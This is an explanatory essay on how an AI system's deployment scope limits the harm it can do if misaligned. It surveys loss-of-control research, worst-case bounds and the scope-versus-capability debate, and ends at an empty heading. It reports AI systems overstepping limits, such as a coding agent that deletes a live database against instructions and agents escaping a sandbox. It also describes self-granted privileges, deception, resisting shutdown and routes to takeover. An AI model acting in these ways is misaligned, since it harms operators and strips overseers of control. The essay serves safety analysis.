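# How deployment scope changes the harm a misaligned AI can do

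## Background: capability, misalignment and loss of control

Deployment scope is everything a deployed AI system can affect. It depends on the system's job, the resources and channels it can reach, and what its operators have authorised it to do with them. Two copies of the same model can have the same abilities but very different scopes.

Suppose a company trains a model and deploys three copies of it. One answers researchers' questions inside a sandbox, a computing environment with no link to anything outside. Another runs air traffic. The third runs the world's production and logistics, down to which factory makes what and which ship carries it.

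The same model may do all of these jobs well if it behaves as its makers intended. If it doesn't, the harm it can do depends heavily on where it is deployed. A bad answer in the sandbox hurts nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. A bad instruction to an aircraft can take effect within minutes. A bad plan for world supply can leave cities short of food, and the people who want to switch the planner off also depend on it for their food.

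The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, lists three conditions for a severe loss of control. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and its deployment must give it the access and opportunity to do so. A model in a sandbox lacks that access for as long as the sandbox holds, whatever its abilities and tendencies.

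### Capability, propensity and misalignment

A capability is something a system can do under ideal conditions, with full resources and good prompting. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, gives the example of a trained model in cold storage, which has the ability to hold a conversation even though nobody can talk to it until an operator loads and runs it. Similarly, a model may be able to browse the web but have no internet connection. Sharkey and colleagues treat ability and access separately. By this definition, a model is as capable in a sandbox as it is when running air traffic control, because a new connection doesn't change its underlying abilities, only what it can do with them right now.

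Propensity is what a system tends to do in real use. Some chatbots refuse to write abusive text. They can write it, as users show when they find a prompt that gets round the refusal, but they usually don't.

A misaligned AI is one whose goals or behaviour depart from what its developers and deployers intended. Misalignment concerns what a system tends to do, so it can occur at any level of capability. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin in a game. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and competently made its way to the old spot. It had learned the wrong goal, and its training scores could not have revealed this. Misalignment can also come from training a system on a poor proxy for the intended goal. Bengio and colleagues report another experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better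 at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

It is hard to establish how strongly real systems tend towards dangerous behaviour. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating of the quality of the evidence rather than the probability of the event. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its laboratory result to hold in real deployment. The studies used models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict is a poor guide to what systems in late 2026 would do.

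In Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues argue that researchers don't agree on which capabilities and propensities could cause a loss of control, or at what level each becomes dangerous. They therefore focus on a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions. A deployer can list what a system is connected to without first determining its goals.

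### Misalignment and pure malfunction

An AI can also do harm without having a wrong goal. Stix and colleagues use the term "pure malfunction" for cases where the system stops working as intended. Their example comes from GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models from OpenAI. When users asked about one very rare string of letters, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. Training had not given it a goal of doing this, even by accident.

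Wider deployment scope increases the harm from both capability failures and misalignment. A garbled reply in a sandbox does little harm, but an equally garbled instruction from a system that tells aircraft which altitude to hold could kill people, whether the cause was a glitch or a misplaced goal.

The cause of a loss of control affects how hard it is to stop. A malfunction may recur, but it does not adapt to attempts to fix it. A capable misaligned system might conceal what it is doing or resist shutdown, because correction would interfere with its goal. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases its priorities on this difference. It argues that where there is no adversary, testing and other standard safety engineering should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, so severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than severe harm from misalignment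 or misuse. Stix and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that because many faults stay unknown until they happen, nobody can show in advance that a system will run its whole service life without one, even if researchers solve alignment.

These positions are compatible, because engineering can make faults rare without eliminating them. Whether rare is good enough depends on the scope of deployment. A research assistant that fails once in a million answers is excellent, but even one bad failure may be too many for an AI that plans the world's supply.

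Stix and colleagues also hold that loss of control is implausible without a malfunction of one sort or the other, which looks too strong. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, borrow methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing, where engineers have long known that accidents can arise from the way components interact, even when none has failed. For example, an AI that writes acceptable code, a reviewer who has learned to trust it and a monitor that checks only some of its work can together drift into a dangerous state. Here too, the amount of harm depends on what systems the code runs.

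### Containment, loss of control and takeover

Containment means keeping a system's effects within the scope its deployer intended. Stix and colleagues cite a coding agent that wiped a live company database after being explicitly told to change nothing. If the agent had only had access to a copy of the database, the same behaviour would have left the live one intact. Containment therefore does not require a well-behaved system. According to Uuk and colleagues, alignment with the developer's intentions is sufficient for control but not necessary, since strong enough safety measures might also contain a misaligned system.

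Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer reliably direct, change or stop an AI system. Definitions vary widely in how severe the situation must be. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, it is enough that people can no longer dependably steer, alter or shut down a model, which on a literal reading includes the case of the deleted database. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for detecting loss of control events from open sources, quotes a policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date". Bengio and colleagues set a much higher bar, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole response framework on the difference between those two outcomes, because responders can plan a recovery only if regaining control is possible.

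The definition of loss of control should also account for time. Carlucci and colleagues, writing about AI agents inside the companies that develop them, count control as lost when people cannot halt or reverse a change soon enough to prevent serious harm. An off switch that takes an hour to reach may be adequate for an AI research assistant but useless for an AI that directs air traffic.

Takeover is a narrower and worse outcome, in which AI systems gain lasting power over human affairs and humans cannot reverse it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) summarises three forms that the philosopher Adam Bales has distinguished. AI systems might actively rule people (domination), strip them of the power to get what they need (incapacitation), or take the key role in determining humanity's future (disenfranchisement). An example of disenfranchisement would be a government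 that survives in name while AI systems make every important decision and can block any attempt to change this.

Loss of control can happen without takeover. If an AI disrupts a country's food deliveries for a month before engineers remove it, people have lost control of their food supply even though no AI gained it. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that disruption alone is enough for loss of control. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they criticize the existing literature, including the *Playbook*, for not defining control. Whether a takeover would also require self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could maintain and copy itself with no humans alive, is a separate question about physical production.

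### Three degrees of loss of control

The *Playbook* sorts events into three bands. Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain, such as the deleted database. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control covers harm that is permanent and as severe as possible, and the leading example is human extinction.

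Stix and colleagues arrived at the bands by reviewing 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They looked for passages that explained in causal detail how an AI could bring about some outcome, and kept those that fitted any of four published definitions of loss of control. This left 40 scenarios, of which twelve had outcomes concrete enough to cost in dollars. For half of the twelve, they used an existing estimate for a similar disaster, and for the other half they made their own rough calculation. They classified eight of the twelve as bounded and four as strict.

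The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is a cost of about $1.4 billion. This is the inflation-adjusted value of the $1 billion threshold that the 2011 US Strategic National Risk Assessment used to count a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. The choice of threshold was somewhat arbitrary, since the same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and several other hazards. All twelve scenarios cost more than $1.4 billion, so Stix and colleagues infer that writers on loss of control do not have everyday AI errors in mind.

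To plot the scenarios they converted dollars into a severity score from 0 to 100:

severity = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The score is the base-10 logarithm of the loss in dollars, expressed as a percentage of the logarithm of 550 trillion, which is about 14.74. A loss of $1 scores 0, and a loss of $550 trillion, slightly more than the price assigned to human extinction, scores 100. A loss of $1.4 billion has a logarithm of about 9.15 and scores about 62, while a loss of $100 billion has a logarithm of 11 and scores about 75. Each tenfold increase in the loss adds just under 7 points.

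| Event | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for bounded loss of control | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| An AI steals from financial systems | $3 billion | 64 |
| Illustrative loss | $100 billion | 75 |
| A security AI locks US administrators out of critical systems | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
| An engineered pandemic kills 25% to 35% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Human extinction | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

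The bounded band in the table covers a wide range of harm. It includes both the theft and the pandemic, though the pandemic does 40,000 times as much harm. The logarithmic scale also compresses differences at the top, so the death of a third of humanity scores about 4 points below the death of everyone.

### What the numbers can support

The cost estimates are rough. For the security AI that locks administrators out, Stix and colleagues scaled up the damage from two hurricanes, Sandy and Maria, to the whole United States, and got a range from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion. For extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth with an older estimate that valued each life at $50,000. They acknowledge much of this imprecision. They concede in a footnote that extinction is unusually easy to price, which probably inflates its share of the twelve, and Apollo Research describes the taxonomy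 as approximate. The range they give for the plotted scenarios mistakenly starts at $30 billion, although their appendix prices one at $3 billion. The split of eight to four reflects which scenarios people have described in enough detail to cost, so it doesn't show which outcome is more likely.

The more serious weakness is the second axis. The *Playbook* plots every scenario by severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Scenarios rarely contain enough detail to put a dollar figure on persistence, so Stix and colleagues used the same figure for both. Every point therefore falls on the diagonal, and the second axis adds no independent evidence. They argue that disasters which last longer generally cost more, as blackouts and recessions do. That is fair as a rule of thumb, but it assumes the correlation that a two-axis graph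 should test, and they leave scenarios where severity and persistence diverge to future research. Uuk and colleagues nonetheless describe bounded loss of control as high in severity and low in persistence, a combination that the plotted data cannot show.

Deployment scope might affect the severity of harm differently from its permanence. A failure in air traffic could be very severe but end within hours, once controllers ground the fleet. A takeover that left everyone alive and well fed might cost little in dollars but last forever. Such a takeover is hard to classify under the *Playbook*. One of its four strict scenarios, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, is about permanent disempowerment, in which humanity can never again determine its own future. Stix and colleagues assessed it as extinction because Dung thinks extinction is its most likely form. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*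 distinguishes permanent disempowerment from extinction, and notes that a permanent loss of control need not lead to extinction or even to catastrophe.

A scale that doesn't use prices avoids some of these problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses warning levels from 0 to 5, based on where worrying behaviour has appeared. At Level 1 it has appeared only in research settings, at Level 3 it shows consistent patterns across several real deployments, and at Level 5 corrective measures no longer work and harm occurs at scale. The levels suit a technology that spreads gradually, with small incidents before large ones. But if an operator put a model in charge of world supply straight from the laboratory, the warning level could jump directly from 1 to 5.

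## What deployment scope consists of and how it limits harm

A system's deployment scope has three parts, which Stix and colleagues call its deployment context, affordances and permissions.

### Context, affordances and permissions

A deployment context combines what an AI is used for with the environment it is used in. Stix and colleagues give the example of a military that uses one AI to scan and transliterate archive documents and another in a live targeting system. Both operate in the same environment, but a targeting mistake can kill the wrong people, while an archive mistake spoils a document. Stix and colleagues count only the targeting system as a "high-stakes" context.

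On their account, a context is high-stakes if a malfunction there would foreseeably do severe damage and the setting is so complex or fast-moving that one failure can set off others before anyone steps in. A model isn't necessarily more likely to malfunction in such a context. Their initial list of these contexts covers critical national infrastructure, the military, and AI research and development. They would refuse a few deployments, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards.

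The stakes of an AI deployment are hard to judge from its sector alone. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) discusses an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI, but that figure includes lower-stakes uses such as transcribing dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% of the doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

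An affordance is a resource or channel through which a system can affect the world, such as internet access, an email account or a robot arm. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a given way. Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a social media site. An AI may be able to open and read the site but have no permission to post. Another AI may have permission to post but no connection to the site, so it cannot post until someone connects it.

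How a deployer enforces a permission matters a great deal. The AI can't post from its account on the site if the account has no posting rights. If the account has those rights and the AI is just told not to use them, the limit holds only as long as the AI follows instructions. Only instructions restrained the coding agent that wiped a live database. If a system may be misaligned, its deployer should not count an unenforced prohibition as a limit.

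Permissions also affect how much of an AI's activity people can see. Stix and colleagues point out that an AI with permission to run any code on a machine can do so without its overseer knowing.

Applied to the three copies of one model, the framework gives something like this:

| | Research sandbox | Air traffic | World supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Answering researchers' questions | Keeping aircraft apart and on time | Planning what factories make and ships carry |
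| Affordances | A text window | Radar data and links to aircraft | Links to factories, ports and carriers |
| Permissions | Reply when asked | Assign routes and altitudes | Place orders and allocate freight |

Bengio and colleagues use a slightly different set of three: criticality, access and permissions. Access is another name for affordances, the resources and channels through which a system can affect the world, and permissions mean the same in both sets. Stix co-wrote Bengio and colleagues' report, so the overlap is not independent support for the framework.

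Criticality is the importance of the systems that the AI interacts with, such as energy grids, financial systems and cloud computing platforms. A deployment context describes the AI's job, while criticality lets a deployer rank quite different jobs by importance. Bengio and colleagues contrast an AI that has access to cloud infrastructure with a customer service chatbot. Even if the same model runs both, only the AI with cloud access has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy a model's weights elsewhere.

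### Where the term "affordance" comes from

Stix and colleagues took their definition of affordances from Sharkey and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 about an AI system's "available affordances." Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a system's absolute capabilities, which it keeps even in cold storage, from its contextual capabilities, or what it can do right now with the affordances it has.

They also define reachable capabilities, which include anything the system could do after using its present affordances to get new ones. In their example, a model such as GPT-4 can't add two six-digit numbers by itself, but with a web browser it can find a calculator and get the right answer. By granting the browser, the deployer also gave the model access to the calculator and everything else on the web that a browser can operate, without deciding on each one.

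A deployer who lists only the tools a system starts with will underestimate its scope. Sharkey and colleagues name some things that determine a system's affordances but would not appear on such a list. One is the number of people the system interacts with, so a chatbot with a hundred million users has greater affordances than the same chatbot with a hundred. Another is whether the system has a live connection to the outside world during training, which could give it dangerous affordances before anybody has deployed it. They therefore recommend auditing every proposal to widen a system's affordances, not only its first release.

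Some writers use "affordance" differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a governance framework for AI agents, starts from a definition by Gaver (1991). It classes an agent's components and design as affordances, and running code or altering the agent's permissions as capabilities. For Sharkey and colleagues, a code interpreter is an affordance, and skill at using one is a capability. An auditor who reports that a company has "limited the system's capabilities" could therefore mean that the model is less skilled or that someone has disconnected a tool. These are very different assurances, because reconnecting a tool is much easier than retraining a skill.

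The framework has good reason to look beyond individual tools, because one tool can allow actions with very different consequences. A single connector to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit its own, but an inventory of tools would list both as "access to GitHub."

### The argument for limiting harm through scope

The case for controlling an AI through its scope rests on four premises:

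1. An AI affects the world only through channels.
2. Its deployers choose those channels.
3. The worst harm it can do is no greater than the channels allow.
4. The channels stay as the deployers granted them.

If all four are true, deployers can cap the harm from an AI without knowing what its goals are or how capable it is.

If "channel" includes a person who reads an AI's answers and acts on them, as well as a network or machinery, it is hard to deny that an AI acts only through channels. A model with none of these cannot affect anything outside its computer.

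Deployers choose the channels in principle, but in practice their control is often weak. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone who downloads them becomes a deployer and can connect the model to whatever they like. A thief who steals the weights can do the same. Even a careful company may give a model more access than it intends. Carlucci and colleagues list eight hazardous states that could lead to loss of control inside an AI developer, and the first is an AI holding technical permissions beyond what its task requires. An engineer can create this state without any help from the AI, by reusing an administrator's account because setting up a restricted one takes longer.

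Bengio and colleagues expect competition to put deployers under pressure to cut back on safeguards, including limits on access and permissions, when these are costly or slow to develop.

By definition, harm cannot exceed what an AI's channels allow, but a channel's reach includes everything that happens downstream of it. An air traffic AI might have links only to aircraft, yet a day of cancelled flights also delays medicines, mail and repair crews. Stix and colleagues therefore ask deployers to consider every action that an affordance could enable, and to check for failures that could cascade through connected systems, whether or not those systems use AI. Even when an AI has few connections, many things usually depend on them, and deployers tend to discover some of these dependencies during outages.

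### A bound on the worst case

Some notation makes the claim about worst cases more precise, but it is only an illustration, because nobody can list every action a real system could take or quantify the harm from each.

Let S(A) be the set of all courses of action open under deployment A, and let h(s) be the harm that a course of action s would do. The worst case under A is the largest harm in the set:

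W(A) = max h(s), for s in S(A)

Now suppose that every course of action open under deployment A is also open under deployment B, so that S(A) is a subset of S(B). Then:

W(A) ≤ W(B)

The most harmful course of action under A is also available under B, so the worst case under B must be at least as bad as the worst case under A.

The bound doesn't depend on the AI's goals. It doesn't depend on the AI's skill either, because S(A) can include actions the present model is too weak to find. If a deployer switches to a much more capable model and changes nothing else, the bound stays the same.

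The inequality applies only when one deployment contains the other. An AI that can read and edit hospital records can do everything that a read-only version can, so its worst case is at least as bad. It doesn't apply to air traffic and world supply, because each AI can do harm that the other can't. The air traffic AI can send two aircraft to the same altitude, and the supply AI can leave a city without grain. World supply probably has the worse worst case because so many people depend on it, but that doesn't follow from the inequality.

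The same action can do more harm in the wider deployment, although the inequality was also based on the assumption that the harm is equal in both. If an AI stops working in the sandbox, some researchers lose an afternoon, but if it stops working in world supply, people could go hungry because they have come to rely on it and may have scrapped whatever they used before. Carlucci and colleagues list this kind of dependence as a separate hazard, in which the way a system is built in prevents people from safely rolling it back or shutting it down. Dependence makes the worst case under the wider deployment even worse, so the inequality still holds.

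Giving an AI more possible actions can't make its worst case milder if everything else stays the same, but real deployers usually change something else too, such as the safeguards. An air traffic AI with wide powers and trained controllers ready to countermand it may have a milder worst case than one with narrower powers that nobody is watching.

### Why expected harm is different

It is tempting to conclude that a wider scope always makes an AI more dangerous. This doesn't follow, because the worst case says nothing about how likely it is. Expected harm weights each outcome by its probability:

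E(A) = sum of P(s | A) × h(s), over all s in S(A)

Here P(s | A) is the probability that the AI takes course of action s under deployment A. It depends on the AI's capability (what it is able to do) and its propensity (what it tends to do). Giving the AI new options also changes how often it uses the old ones.

Take an air traffic AI that can reroute aircraft in flight but can't hold them on the ground. Suppose it mishandles a rush of traffic on one day in 100, at a cost of $10 million in diversions and delays. The expected cost is $100,000 a day. Its operators then let it hold departures as well. Bad rushes fall to one day in 1,000, which costs $10,000 a day on average. But the AI can now ground the whole country by mistake. Say this costs $200 million and happens on one day in 10,000, which adds $20,000 a day. The worst case has become twenty times as bad, while the expected cost has fallen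 from $100,000 to $30,000. (All of these figures are invented.)

Now suppose that the AI is misaligned. Its operators wanted safe and punctual flights, but in training it learned only to minimise near misses, which it can do by grounding every flight. If it does this on one day in ten, the expected cost is over $20 million a day. The extra permission and the worst case are the same as before, but the permission makes the misaligned system about 200 times more costly, whereas it made the reliable one about three times safer.

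An operator can have good reasons for widening an AI's scope and still be making a terrible mistake, because the decision depends on probabilities estimated from the AI's past behaviour, and a misaligned AI might behave well until it gets the new permission. The worst-case bound on harm is useful because it doesn't rely on those probabilities, but it is a poor guide on its own. Someone who considered only the worst case would never let an AI do anything important, and by the same reasoning would not let human pilots fly aircraft.

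Greater capability can reduce expected harm, because the AI makes fewer mistakes, or increase it, because an AI with a bad goal is better at finding harmful ways to pursue it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) rejects the simple rule that more capable AI means greater danger. It treats severity as depending on a combination of factors, including capability, autonomy, external access, persistence, safeguards and the ability to recover. It rightly avoids multiplying these factors into a single risk score. Multiplication would imply that a system with almost no autonomy carries almost no risk, yet a person can do severe harm with a system that only follows orders.

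### Does scope stay as granted?

The remaining premise is that the channels stay as the deployers granted them. A system's granted scope is the scope its deployer meant to give it. Its effective scope is everything it can affect, including through people, software flaws and connected systems. The worst-case bound always applies to the effective scope, but to the granted scope only when the two are the same. An AI's effective scope can come to exceed its granted scope in many ways.

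Sharkey and colleagues at first treat capability and affordances as independent, so a deployer can increase either one without changing the other. They then qualify this, because highly capable models are more attractive to thieves and may also be better able to copy themselves off the systems they run on. At high levels of capability, affordances could therefore start to rise with capability, and the deployer would no longer be able to control scope separately.

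Some affordances are meant for obtaining others, so an AI that has them can expand its scope beyond what it was granted. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI that can create cloud accounts and manage credentials, and so could allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges.

### Power or capability?

How much weight to put on scope is part of a larger dispute about whether AI's capability or its power matters more. Power here means roughly how much a system can change in the world. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that talk of "superintelligence" conflates the two, and they aim to split intelligence into "distinct underlying concepts, capability and power" (quoted in a blog post by Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

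In their follow-up guide, Narayanan and Kapoor restate their argument that AI does good and harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it. A long chain of events connects development to deployment, which gives companies, regulators and users many places to intervene. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An air traffic AI that became ten times better at planning would still have only the links to aircraft that engineers had installed. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that doing so "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

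*Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a diagram in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay that shows two views of how greater capability could lead to loss of control. On the superintelligence view, a more capable model is more or less automatically a more powerful one, and the remaining problem is how to keep control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that capability leads to power, because people have to give the system power and institutions can stop them.

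They support this with evidence that institutions change slowly. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise. Malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation all discourage doctors from handing diagnosis to a chatbot. This is decent evidence that people will be slow to grant AI a wide scope in some fields, but not that an AI would stay within its scope once it had one. A slow rollout gives people more time to notice trouble, but the system they end up with might be just as hard to contain. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, similarly argues that the effects of AI may well be gradual at first, but that this doesn't show AI is continuous with past technologies.

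The opposing view is that no limit on scope will last once AI is capable enough. Stix and colleagues think that limits on context, affordances and permissions can reduce the risk now and in the near future, but they expect these limits to become harder to maintain. Narrow scope makes an AI less useful, so companies and governments will have growing reasons to widen it. More advanced systems might also persuade or compel people to grant them more scope, or get round the limits in ways nobody can currently foresee.

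Stix and colleagues expect society to end up in a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI has, or could obtain, enough capability, access and permission to cause a loss of control, and only a malfunction or a misaligned goal is needed to trigger it. They argue that most paths from there eventually lead to loss of control. That claim depends heavily on the word "eventually", since almost any risk that never falls to zero will materialise given enough time, and they explicitly offer no estimate of likelihood. They don't think loss of control is inevitable, and they want governments and companies to prevent it indefinitely with threat modelling, emergency plans, monitoring and technical constraints. Narayanan and Kapoor also want controls of this general kind, but the two groups disagree about how long such controls would last against a very capable system.

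Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, it would be harder for an AI to persuade people to widen its deployment scope. But scope could widen anyway, because people who give an AI more permissions usually aren't acting against their own interests, at least as they see them. They get a more useful system today, and the risk falls mostly on other people or comes later.

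The other big question is what happens if AI systems start to improve themselves, with each generation building a better one. Scott Alexander, who helped write the *AI 2027* forecast of rapid progress towards superintelligence, treats this as central. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement would not overcome the external limits on AI's power. In September 2025 they also thought that AI developers were nowhere close to it, but that judgement is now too old to rely on. They admit in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. This fits poorly with their main argument, because if the limits were external, it shouldn't matter much how the AI got its abilities.

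"External" covers two very different kinds of limit, physical limits and human decisions. An AI with no connection to a power station cannot create one by thinking. A manager's refusal to install that connection is a human decision, and it is external only in that someone other than the AI makes it. An AI that is more useful, more trusted or more persuasive can change such decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong for physical limits, but those limits usually stay in place because of a person's decision.

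They partly acknowledge this by calling their position as much a prescription as a prediction. The prescription is sensible, since deployers should keep AI's power limited even as its capability grows. But the prediction holds only if deployers keep doing so while their competitors offer faster service by relaxing the limits. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same race as a gap between AI's capabilities and society's capacity to understand, constrain and interrupt it. They caution that a widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, since the safeguards may have started with plenty of margin. A constant gap doesn't prove that an arrangement is safe either, since it may have been unsafe to begin with.

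## An AI that only receives and returns information

The copy of the model in the research sandbox has the narrowest scope of the three because it can only receive and return text. Sandboxes can fail, as one did in July 2026 when OpenAI agents under test broke into another company's systems. Even if this one holds, the model still has an input and an output, because it would be useless without them.

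The input limits what the AI can learn about the world, and the output limits what it can change. The harm it can do also depends on how people use its answers. An AI that understands very little could cause a disaster if a government did whatever it recommended, while one with a perfect understanding of physics does no harm if nobody reads its answers.

### How much can an AI learn from a few pictures?

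*That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, is the best-known argument that a great deal can be learned from very little data. In the story, the average human has an IQ of 140 and people as intelligent as Einstein are common. One night, stars across the galaxy start to brighten or dim, timed so that one change reaches Earth each second. Each change is one bit. The changes stop after a month and a half, for a total of 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte.

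Physicists and cryptographers work out that the bits form a grid of 256 rows. To test their theories, they show bright students the first 32 rows and see how well the students can predict the other 224. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and it turns out to show the same scene a moment after the first. By the third grid, humanity has a decent theory of how objects move in the senders' five-dimensional world.

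The humans in the story represent a superintelligent AI, and the slow-witted senders are us. Yudkowsky concludes that a "Bayesian superintelligence" with a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps it would still rank Newton's theory higher. One frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass. "Bayesian" means that the AI gives every hypothesis a probability and revises it correctly as data arrive.

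The third frame matters because two positions give a speed, while three give an acceleration:

a = (x3 − 2·x2 + x1) / t²

Here x1, x2 and x3 are the apple's positions and t is the time between frames. At 30 frames a second, a falling apple moves about 1.1 cm further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. The AI wouldn't have centimetres or seconds as units, but it could measure the same change in pixels per frame.

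Yudkowsky accepts that a finite amount of data can support only a limited number of conclusions, but thinks the limit is much higher than people imagine. One extra bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. At that rate, 20 bits can narrow a million equally likely hypotheses down to one, and a colour photograph can contain millions of bits.

His benchmark is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could run. Each starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit needed to write it down. A theory that takes 8,000 bits to state would start at about 2^−8000, so it would need roughly 8,000 bits of favourable evidence to become a serious contender. A photograph has more than enough bits, if they are the right ones. (Nobody can actually run Solomonoff induction, which would take infinite computing power.)

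### Why falling apples are poor evidence about gravity

In 2023 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger with a PhD in computational physics, went through Yudkowsky's claim step by step. The blogger takes the claim to mean that the AI would consider Newtonian gravity highly probable after three frames, and general relativity fairly probable after one frame of an apple and one of grass.

titotal concedes quite a lot. From two frames of a slightly rotating apple, an AI might work out that objects exist and that space has three dimensions, because points near the middle of the red patch move further than points near its edge. A third frame could suggest acceleration. But the returns then diminish quickly, since frame 2,001 of a falling apple adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

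The bigger problem is that the frames don't show masses attracting each other. Take two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart. Newton's law gives the force between them:

F = G·m1·m2 / r² = (6.67 × 10^−11 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10^−12 newtons

Dividing the force by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10^−11 metres per second squared. In ten seconds each apple would move just over a billionth of a metre, the width of about a dozen hydrogen atoms. Alone in a vacuum, the two apples would meet in a little over a day. (titotal gives a smaller acceleration and a time of five days, but this error doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of about 0.02 newtons, over seven billion times the gravitational pull between the apples. More footage wouldn't necessarily average out the effect of the breeze, because neighbouring apples also disturb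 the air around each other.

The webcam therefore shows two apples falling side by side at the same rate and not approaching each other, which looks like evidence against Newton's theory of gravity. The AI could instead suppose that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's explanation, it would have to assume there was an unseen object some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two balls in the eighteenth century, but he needed a purpose-built balance, enclosed to keep out draughts.

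General relativity would be even harder to deduce. The evidence that favoured it over Newton's theory came from a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit and from starlight that bends by 1.75 arcseconds, about one two-thousandth of a degree, as it grazes the Sun. titotal also reveals at the end of the post that its pictures of an apple and grass are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's, so an AI that had deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about how they were made.

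### The best answers to titotal

Bayes' rule shows where the disagreement lies. Let E be Einstein's theory, N Newton's and D the frames:

P(E | D) / P(N | D) = [P(D | E) / P(D | N)] × [P(E) / P(N)]

Both theories predict the same pixels, so the first bracket equals 1 and the frames leave the odds between the theories unchanged. Defenders of Yudkowsky point out that the frames therefore don't favour Newton either, and the AI has to choose by simplicity. Einstein's equations are short for anyone fluent in the geometry of curved spaces. They are much harder to calculate with than Newton's, but that doesn't make them more complicated.

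This is a good reply to the claim that the AI would choose Newton's theory by default. But it doesn't rule out a third theory, that things accelerate downwards, which is simpler than both and fits the frames just as well. The AI's hypothesis must also describe a camera, an apple and a planet, which probably takes far more bits than the laws of physics do. The shortest complete explanation of the frames could easily combine the wrong physics with a simpler account of the camera.

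Another answer is that a real photograph records much more than motion. It has shadows, refraction in water droplets and coloured fringes from the lens, which might lead an AI from optics to electromagnetism and then to relativity. But titotal doubts this too, because each step requires something else the AI doesn't know. For example, even if the AI could reconstruct the spectrum of the light, it would need to know what temperature is to interpret it.

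Yudkowsky's claim is also easier to defend because he says only that general relativity would be under consideration. An AI that had listed every short mathematical theory would have included it before seeing any apple. The apple would then have contributed nothing, though, and the AI couldn't do much with one theory among billions.

titotal is right about the apple. Yudkowsky's more general point, that people extract far less from data than the data contain, is much harder to dismiss. The organiser of a real puzzle contest inspired by the story allowed two weeks for decoding a binary "alien message", and according to *alien message contest solution* the participants needed only two days. However, a short computer program had generated that message, so there was a short and exact explanation to find. In a similar challenge, the file was a disguised photograph of a bismuth crystal. A solver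 worked out the error-checking bits, the camera's colour filter and even the artificial noise, but learned nothing useful about bismuth.

Current AI can also predict data very well without finding the law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on 10 million sequences of planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity. A follow-up paper, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), traced what such a network learns to assumptions built into its design, so the earlier failure is weak evidence of any fixed limit on AI.

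The most important point for containment in titotal's reply is that an AI that can only watch can't run its own experiments. Scientists discovered the laws of physics by isolating one variable at a time with equipment built for the purpose. The AI would have to ask somebody to do this for it, so how much it could learn would depend on what people do with its output.

### A model trained on human text already has the textbook

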